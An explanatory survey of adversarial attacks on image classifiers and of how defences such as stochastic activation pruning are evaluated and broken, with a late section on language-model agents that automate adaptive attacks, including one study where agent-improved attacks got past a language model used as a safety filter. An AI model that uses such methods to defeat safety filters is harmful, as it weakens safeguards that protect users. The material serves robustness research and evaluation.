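# Activation transformations and the characterisation of adversarial regions as defences for neural networks

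## What are adversarial examples, and what do these defences try to do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet had recognised correctly. They changed each colour value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered picture a gibbon with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) had already described the phenomenon, using a simple optimisation procedure to find the altered images. These images lie in small "pockets" that random sampling around a photograph rarely hits.

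The practical worry is clearest when someone gains from the error. If a malware writer can make small edits that get the malware past a classifier and leave it working, the classifier no longer serves its purpose.

Among the many proposed defences, two families use the network's internal signals. One changes these signals, for instance by deleting some at random, in the hope that the attacker's alteration loses its effect as it passes through the network. The other measures where an input's signals lie and rejects the input if adversarial examples tend to produce signals in the same region.

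### Layers, activations and logits

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network therefore receives each image as a vector x of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

The network passes this vector through a chain of layers. In the simplest design, layer i takes the output of the layer before it and computes

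hᵢ = ReLU(Aᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from h₀ = x.

Here Aᵢ is a matrix of weights and bᵢ is a vector of constants, both learned during training, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The numbers in hᵢ are the layer's activations. A layer with 640 units produces 640 activations for each image, so each image corresponds to a point in a 640-dimensional activation space, and one can compare how close different images are in that space.

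The last layer produces one score per class. These scores are called logits and written Z(x). A final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Class i gets probability exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ), and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

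### Perturbation budgets

Researchers usually define a "slight" change by setting a limit ε, the perturbation budget, on the distance between the original x and the altered x′. Most papers use one of two distances.

The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change all 3,072 values, but none by more than ε. The standard setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, which is 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an image file. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The attacker can spread this evenly, changing each value by about 0.009, or change a single value by half its range.

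Neither distance matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, although nobody would notice the shift. The budgets are a convention that makes defences comparable.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the weakness with a calculation that doesn't require a neural network. They considered a score that is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. Adding a change η to the inputs changes the score by w·η. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, they move the score most by raising the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε × m × n.

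Suppose that each of the 3,072 weights for a CIFAR-10 image has size 0.01. Changing each input value by 0.031, with the sign chosen to raise the score, raises it by 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.95. If the score is the gap between two logits, this multiplies the odds between the two classes by about 2.6. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.017, some 55 times less, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. The attacker's advantage comes from getting all the signs right, and it grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each one stays the same.

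Real linear classifiers fail in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of small greyscale digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel was changed by 0.25.

It is less clear whether the same account explains deep networks. ReLU networks are linear only in pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with more bends along the attacker's direction than along a random one. That contradicts the assumption that the network is linear around the image. But Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from clean images to their adversarial versions and found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost steadily. Both findings can be true, since the logit can rise at a nearly constant rate even if its slope changes slightly at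 many points. The sum above is best taken as a reason why high-dimensional inputs are easy to attack, not as a full theory of deep networks.

### Three attacks

Attackers use the gradient to find the right signs. Training uses a loss L(x, y), a number that is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient in both cases.

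The fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

The attack changes every input value by the maximum allowed amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear score, and although it is only an approximation for a deep network, it often works. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 89.8% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 66.3% when the attack changed each value by one brightness level, and to 56.4% when it changed each value by two.

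Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π clips every value that differs from the original by more than ε back to the limit. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat it from other starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss.

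The Carlini–Wagner attack turns the problem round. PGD fixes the budget and looks for the worst outcome within it, whereas Carlini and Wagner fix the outcome, a chosen wrong class t, and look for the smallest change that produces it. Their ℓ2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second compares the target's logit with the highest logit among the other classes, and is positive while another class leads. Once the target leads by κ, the second term stops falling, and the search can only improve the result by reducing the distance. The parameter κ therefore sets how confident the network must be in the wrong class. At κ = 0 the image only just crosses into the wrong class, while at κ = 5 the target is at least 148 times as probable as the next most probable class. A binary search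 picks the constant c, because too small a value leaves the label unchanged and too large a value distorts the image more than necessary.

The choice of logits over probabilities matters because, around a clean image, the probabilities hardly respond to small changes. For a loss built on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth there, compared with one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places. With logits, their attack succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. This defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

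All three attacks need informative gradients. A defence can therefore defeat them by making the gradients uninformative, without removing the adversarial examples. This effect is known as obfuscated gradients.

### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defence works means little until its designer specifies which attackers it works against. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats this specification, called the threat model, as part of the defence itself, because without it no experiment could prove the claim wrong. The budget defines what the attacker may do, separately from what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge.

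An oblivious attacker does not know about the defence and attacks the undefended network. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and its training procedure, but has neither the trained defence nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute on similar data, attack that, and try the resulting images on the real system. This often works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network frequently fools another. A white-box attacker knows the network and the defence in full, including all weights. If the defence uses randomness, the white-box attacker knows how it makes its random draws but not their outcomes.

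Resisting an oblivious attacker is the minimum requirement, and a defence that fails against one will also fail against stronger attackers. Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives two reasons for this: full knowledge permits the strongest attacks, and a defence that depends on secrecy is at risk once the secret gets out. Full knowledge also allows adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used such attacks to get around all thirteen published defences they examined.

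### Adversarial training

The defence against which researchers measure most others leaves the network's structure alone and changes its training. Adversarial training shows the network adversarial examples with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max L(θ, x + δ, y), the maximum running over all δ within the budget.

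Here θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, computes the loss on the altered images, updates the weights, and then attacks the updated network again. Training with the one-step attack takes less computation but does not work at large budgets, because the network learns to handle that attack's narrow range of examples and remains vulnerable to PGD.

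The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained in this way classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Accuracy under attack has since improved, but slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of such models, lists an ordinary network at 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. Its top entry, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

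Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models from the leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 percentage points lower.

### A correct answer or a refusal

A defence can try to produce the correct answer despite the attack, or to detect the attack and reject the input.

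Defences that aim at a correct answer are measured by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. A better attack can only lower this figure. As a common minimum, most evaluations now include AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench publishes each model's AutoAttack result next to the lowest robust accuracy demonstrated for it, and the two sometimes differ by several percentage points.

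A defence that refuses inputs needs a detector, which scores how suspicious each input is and rejects those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more normal inputs, so a detection rate is meaningful only alongside the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs rejected. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of the attacks meant a false-positive rate of 40%. If 10 of every 10,000 inputs were attacks, a detector with those rates would stop 7 of them and reject almost 4,000 normal inputs.

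Many papers summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, it can make a detector look more useful than it is. A detector that catches nothing until it rejects 5% of normal inputs, and catches everything from there on, has an AUC of 0.95 but gives no protection to an operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms.

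Two papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations illustrate the two families. Dhillon and colleagues propose stochastic activation pruning, which aims to make the network answer correctly. It randomly sets some of each layer's activations to zero, mostly small ones, and enlarges the rest to compensate. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) study adversarial regions in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. These regions are the connected sets of points around adversarial examples that fool the network in a similar way. They train a detector on a measure of how quickly the number of neighbours around an input grows with distance in activation space.

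## How can one tell whether such a defence works?

Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of realistic size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that the calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no efficient general method is known. Attacking the network gives only an upper bound. If 60% of the images survive, one cannot tell from that figure whether the network resists most changes within the budget or the attack was poor.

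Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) observe in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its designer would have to show that no attack can work. Much of the skill in evaluating a defence is finding out whether an attack failed because the network is robust or for some other reason.

### Obfuscated gradients

One common reason a defence only appears to work is obfuscated gradients, where the defence's design leaves the attacker with gradients that are missing, random or misleading. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

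Shattered gradients are nonexistent or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step without a useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel normally does not change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change big enough to reach the next level can still alter the network's answer. Shattering can also be accidental, as when a chain of logarithms and exponentials produces numbers that the computer cannot store accurately.

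Stochastic gradients come from randomness at test time. The defence might delete random activations or resize the image by a random amount, so each run computes a slightly different function. A direction that raises the loss in one run may not do so in the next.

Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence repeats a computation many times and feeds each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies one factor for each repetition, so the gradient can become too small or too large to be of much use to an attacker. Fifty factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻¹⁵, and fifty factors of 1.5 give about 600 million.

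### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five evaluation results that indicate obfuscated gradients. None of them could occur if the gradient attack were working properly.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. An attacker who may take many steps can do at least as well as one who takes a single step. If the iterative attack does worse, its search has probably become stuck.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A black-box attack uses only the network's outputs, or images made against a different network. White-box attackers could ignore their extra knowledge and do the same, so they should never do worse.
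3. Attacks without a budget fail on some images. With no limit on the change, the attacker could replace the photograph with one of another class. Any accuracy above 0% therefore reflects a failed search.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Random noise moves a score far less than a change with well-chosen signs, so it should succeed only where the gradient attack succeeds too.
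5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Everything that a small budget permits, a larger one permits as well, and a much larger budget should bring many more successes.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, showed a warning sign in its designers' own results: a black-box attack succeeded more often than a white-box one. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that on a ten-step scale 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the designers' white-box attack. Accuracy fell to 67% on black-box images, which were made against a different network.

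Evidence of robustness is easy to misread. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that combines several networks using error-correcting codes. Its designers plotted accuracy against the perturbation budget and took the falling curve as a sign that the defence was robust. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey. An unstable sequence of logarithms in the code caused the high accuracy. Once Tramèr and colleagues had removed it and strengthened the attack, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

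Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but many later papers treated passing all five checks as proof that a defence did not rely on obfuscated gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample, parametric noise injection, which passes all five checks. This defence adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. They tested it on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a budget of 4/255. An adversarially trained network without the noise kept 50.9% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack, and adding noise to the weights seemed to raise this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the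 defence.

The same reversal occurred under PGD for every variant Popovic and colleagues tried, including those on a second type of network. A warning sign is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the absence of all five proves little. They recommend adding the averaged attack to the list, and concede that even the longer list may miss some cases.

### BPDA: a stand-in for the missing derivative

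Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to overcome shattered gradients. At each step, an attack runs forwards through the defence to find out what the network answers, and backwards to find out how to change the image. BPDA relies on the fact that only the backward pass needs a derivative.

The defence that rounds pixel values applies the rounding g and then the network f. One step of the attack goes as follows.

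1. Round the current image x and run the network on g(x), exactly as the real defence would.
2. Compute the loss and backpropagate through the network as far as the rounded image.
3. Pretend that the rounding has derivative 1, and copy the gradient unchanged to x.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step from x, clip the result to the budget, and start again.

The attacker replaces the useless gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at g(x). This is reasonable because rounding changes the image only slightly, so g(x) ≈ x. Each step is a little wrong, and the attack often needs more steps than usual, but the errors are small enough for the search to make progress.

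The method also works on any layer inside the network. The attacker finds a smooth function that approximates the layer and uses it on the backward pass only. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps from 0 to 1 with gradual ramps. Without adversarial training, the encoded network had 50% accuracy under its designers' attack with perturbations of up to 0.031. Under BPDA, its accuracy fell to 0% at the same limit and was only 1% at half that limit.

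Keeping the real layer in place on the forward pass matters. Athalye and colleagues also tried using the smooth function on both passes, which amounts to attacking a different network and hoping that the images transfer to the real one. Depending on the defence, this was either many times less effective or completely ineffective.

### EOT: averaging over the randomness

Against a random defence, the attacker should aim to raise the loss on average over the random draws. The technique for doing so, expectation over transformation or EOT, uses the fact that the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

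∇ₓ E[L(f_r(x), y)] = E[∇ₓ L(f_r(x), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓ L(f_rᵢ(x), y).

Here r stands for the random draw and E for the average over all draws. At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defended network n times on the same image with fresh randomness, computes a gradient each time, averages the n gradients, and moves the image in the direction of the average. White-box attackers can do this because they know how the defence makes its draws.

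A simplified calculation shows how much averaging helps. Suppose that for a given pixel value, one random draw gives a gradient with the wrong sign 30% of the time. If the attacker takes 11 independent draws and follows the majority, the sign is wrong only when at least 6 of the 11 draws are wrong. The probability is

Σₖ₌₆¹¹ C(11, k) · 0.3ᵏ · 0.7¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. In the weighted sum considered earlier, where a perfect attack on a CIFAR-10 image moved the score by 0.95, each wrong sign cancels a right one. With 30% of the signs wrong, the score moves by only 0.38. With 8% wrong, it moves by 0.80, most of what a perfect attack achieves.

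More randomness means the attack requires more computation. If a single draw were wrong 45% of the time, the attacker would need about 200 draws to reach the same 8%. Athalye and colleagues do not count this as protection, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. They cite a defence that randomly resizes each image and surrounds it with a random border of zeros. Its designers had considered an attack over many such patterns computationally impossible. EOT reduced the defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0.0%, even though an attack on an image counted as successful only if the network misclassified it in all ten trials.

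Attackers need a different approach when gradients vanish or explode. Some defences first run an optimisation loop that moves the input to the nearest "natural" image, and then classify the result. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged. They write the image as x = h(z), where h is a smooth function that produces only such images, and adjust z instead of x. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterisation.

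### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues used these techniques to re-examine the nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defence | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Images | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
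| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as compression | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
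| Adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budget for the CIFAR-10 rows is 0.031, except for cascade adversarial training, where it is 0.015. Three of the defences also have versions with adversarial training, but the table gives their results without it. Accuracies on different image sets are not comparable, because MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10 and ImageNet is much harder.

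Athalye and colleagues consider six of the seven defences completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly broken. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. An attack using reparameterisation found adversarial examples among the images this network can produce, which would defeat the defence if its search for the closest image were perfect. In practice, the search is imprecise and often disturbs the attacker's image. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded only 45% of the time. Part of the defence's remaining accuracy therefore comes from errors in its search.

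Adversarial training held up better. The attacks succeeded on some images but did not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and their own evaluation had included tests for all five warning signs. Adding a second defence did not help. PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more probable ones before classifying it, gave an adversarially trained network no additional robustness. Thermometer encoding reduced robustness. The combined version's accuracy fell from its reported 80% to 30%, while adversarial training alone reached 47%. The designers of the combined version had trained the network against their own, weaker attack, and this did not prepare it for a stronger one.

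Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but reviewers had accepted all of them, and most of the reported gains came from defects in the attacks. Other researchers therefore began to ask for adaptive tests.

### Adaptive attacks

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified, using everything they know about it and restricted only by the threat model. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change. Athalye and colleagues compare the last adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data, because it should come after the design has stopped changing.

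They also recommend trying several attacks and keeping the attacker's best result for each image. Suppose one attack fools the network on half the images and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves the accuracy at 50%, but an attacker who tries both leaves it at 0%.

Researchers largely adopted this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that came with an adaptive test grew from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The thirteen defences they got around came from leading conferences, and all but a few of the papers included adaptive attacks. In most cases, their attacks reduced accuracy to that of a network without the defence. Unlike the 2018 study, theirs required no new techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out which attack their own defence required.

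The re-evaluations share several features, the most important of which concerns the loss function. A loss is consistent if raising it always brings the attacker closer to success. Many of the losses in the original papers were not consistent, so even a search that maximised the loss perfectly could produce an image that failed as an attack.

The clearest case is asymmetrical adversarial training, which adds ten detectors to a CIFAR-10 classifier, one for each class. The classifier picks a class, and the detector for that class accepts or rejects the image. An attack succeeds only if the classifier picks a wrong class and that class's detector accepts the image. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the score of whichever wrong-class detector had the highest score. If the classifier labels a picture of a dog as a truck but the ship detector has the highest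 score, the attack keeps raising the ship score. Its loss keeps growing, but the truck detector still rejects the image.

Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time. Their attack pushed the classifier towards that class until it led by a small margin, then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for all nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. A second version of the defence has no classifier and picks the class whose detector has the highest score. Against this version, an attack could increase the original loss by raising all ten scores equally, which leaves the answer unchanged. With a better loss, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

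Keeping the attack simple matters nearly as much, partly because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed. One of the thirteen defences combines three networks, random sampling and four terms into a score for each class. Tramèr and colleagues compared the terms and found that only one differed much between classes. An ordinary PGD attack on that term alone brought the classifier's accuracy below 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

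Another defence trains a group of networks to disagree with one another. The evaluators hardly changed the original attack on it. The defence's paper reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%, running 250 steps instead of 10 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images. The defence's designers had used several attacks, but these were so similar that they tended to fail on the same images.

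An attacker should also compute adversarial images against the whole defence. One defence compresses each image before classifying it. Its designers made adversarial images for the classifier alone, compressed them, and found that most no longer worked. This tests only an attacker who doesn't know about the compression. Tramèr and colleagues included the compression when computing gradients, and needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels per image, compared with about 15 for a network with no defence.

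An attack must also account for randomness in the defence. The defence ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers used BPDA for the reconstruction but did not average over the deletions, and accuracy under their attack was 35%. Averaging over 40 random patterns at each step reduced this to 15%. For the version with adversarial training, the same change lowered accuracy from 50% to 32%, whereas adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%. As with thermometer encoding, the designers had trained against an attack that was too weak.

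Tramèr and colleagues do not present these themes as strict rules. Against one defence, they knowingly used an inconsistent loss and still reduced accuracy to 1.5%. They also had to decide when to stop attacking. Against asymmetrical adversarial training, doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. They took this as a sign that the remaining robustness was probably real, but acknowledged that no experiment could prove it. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

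### What AutoAttack and RobustBench standardise

The early stages of an evaluation can follow a fixed procedure, even if nobody can automate the last stage. Many evaluations were poor because of mundane choices, such as a bad step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that removes these choices. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

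Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, which starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best image found so far. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients, so obfuscation does not affect it in the same way.

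The two versions of PGD differ in their loss. One uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which has a weakness. If a designer multiplies all logits by 100, the network's answers stay the same, but the probability of the top class gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The other therefore uses a ratio of logit differences, which in its basic form is

−(Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎),

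where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has logit 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.4. The loss becomes positive once another class overtakes the true one.

A weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is. One CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% clean accuracy kept 79.7% under the cross-entropy attack, but only 41.2% under the attack with the ratio loss and 40.2% under all four attacks together. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

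RobustBench's maintainers repeat each AutoAttack evaluation themselves, under fixed budgets. In 2026, Bunzel still called the leaderboard the most widely used benchmark of its kind.

To keep the comparison fair, Croce and colleagues exclude three types of network: those whose gradients are zero almost everywhere, those that use randomness, and those that run an optimisation loop before answering. These correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. Excluded defences may still be useful, and Croce and colleagues note that randomness can improve robustness. But they think no standard test is reliable for such networks, so each needs its own attack. Many activation transformations are excluded, including those that randomly delete activations, so their designers cannot use a leaderboard ranking to show that the defence works.

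AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of networks that RobustBench admits. It applies the warning sign described above by issuing a warning if its black-box attack, Square Attack, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. In the case that prompted this rule, the original paper reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack found 18.5%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the figure to 7.4%.

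Several later attacks outperform the fixed set. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that records which starting directions worked on the first images it attacked successfully, favours those directions for the other images, and gradually drops the images that are hardest to attack. It reached a lower robust accuracy than existing methods on each of nearly 50 defended networks, with about a tenth of the steps on average. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites another weakness, imbalanced gradients, where one term of the loss dominates and pulls the attack in a poor direction. An attack designed for this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

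For ordinary adversarially trained networks, the remaining error seems to be small. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) combined AutoAttack's most effective component with five alternative versions of PGD. On one CIFAR-10 network, the five results were between 67.25% and 67.31%. A fixed set of attacks is more likely to give badly wrong results on unusual defences. It also does not test detectors, because its attacks search only for a wrong label and none of their losses includes the condition that the detector accept the image.

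### Can AI agents carry out the evaluation?

Designing an adaptive attack involves reading a paper, understanding its code, forming a hypothesis and testing it. Language-model agents can now do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often they succeed.

In each task, an agent receives a paper and its code and must produce a set of adversarial images that defeat the defence. To build the tasks, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers, found 211 suitably varied defences with public code, and got the code running for 46 of them, which gave 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 versions from a self-study course, written to be as simple and readable as possible.

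Their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course versions but only 37% of the real ones. Among single agents, one based on Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the course versions and 13% of the real ones, while one based on the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30%. Most of the improvement was therefore on the untidy code that researchers publish. The agents used models available by mid-2025, so later models would probably break more. Carlini and colleagues caution that they sometimes had to simplify a defence or choose its settings themselves, so an agent's success does not always refute the original method.

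More recent work has agents improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received a library of more than 30 published attacks on language models and a script that scored each new version under a fixed computing budget. The resulting attacks outperformed all the existing ones. Against a language model used as a safety filter, the best succeeded in up to 80% of attempts, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

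These results weaken the claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, at least if agents that adapt to each defence count as automation. *Claudini* recommends that any new defence should at least withstand agent-driven attack. Such a test can discredit a defence but cannot establish that it works. In the early 2025 experiments, some of the defences already had published attacks, and giving the agents the relevant paper did not significantly raise their success rate.

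## Does randomly pruning activations protect a network?

Stochastic activation pruning randomly deletes some of a network's activations on each run. It requires no retraining, so a defender can add it to a trained network. The 2018 re-evaluation broke this defence, but researchers have kept returning to the idea that randomness makes a network harder to attack.

### How the pruning works

Dhillon and colleagues start from game theory. They treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. The defender chooses a rule π for altering the network, and the attacker, who knows π, chooses a rule ρ for altering the image. The defender wants to achieve

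min over π of max over ρ of E[ L(M_p(θ), x + δ, y) ].

Here p is one random draw from π, M_p(θ) is the network after that draw, and δ is a change within the budget, drawn from ρ. In such games the best strategy is generally mixed, meaning that a player chooses at random among several moves, because an opponent can exploit a predictable choice.

The defender randomly prunes activations. Each run of the network takes a layer with activations h₁, …, hₐ through four steps.

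1. Give each activation the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.
2. Draw r times from these probabilities, with replacement, so that the same activation can come up more than once.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The last step divides by the probability that the activation survives. A single draw misses the activation with probability 1 − pⱼ, so all r draws miss it with probability (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. The values below are for a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and r = 4.

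| Activation | Probability per draw | Probability of surviving | Value if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.870 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 3.39 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.91 |

The method is most likely to keep large activations. Some later descriptions reverse this, including that of Athalye and colleagues, who write that the method drops activations with a probability proportional to their size.

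The rescaling keeps each activation's expected value unchanged. The first activation is 4.60 with probability 0.870 and zero otherwise, which averages to 4. Any weighted sum of the activations also keeps its expected value, so pruning would not change the expected output of a linear network. With ReLU, the expected output can change. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(h₁ − 4). Its output is 0 without pruning. With pruning, its output is 0.60 when h₁ survives and 0 otherwise, which averages to about 0.52. Such shifts can accumulate from layer to layer. Dhillon and colleagues show by experiment, not by proof, that the pruned network still classifies well.

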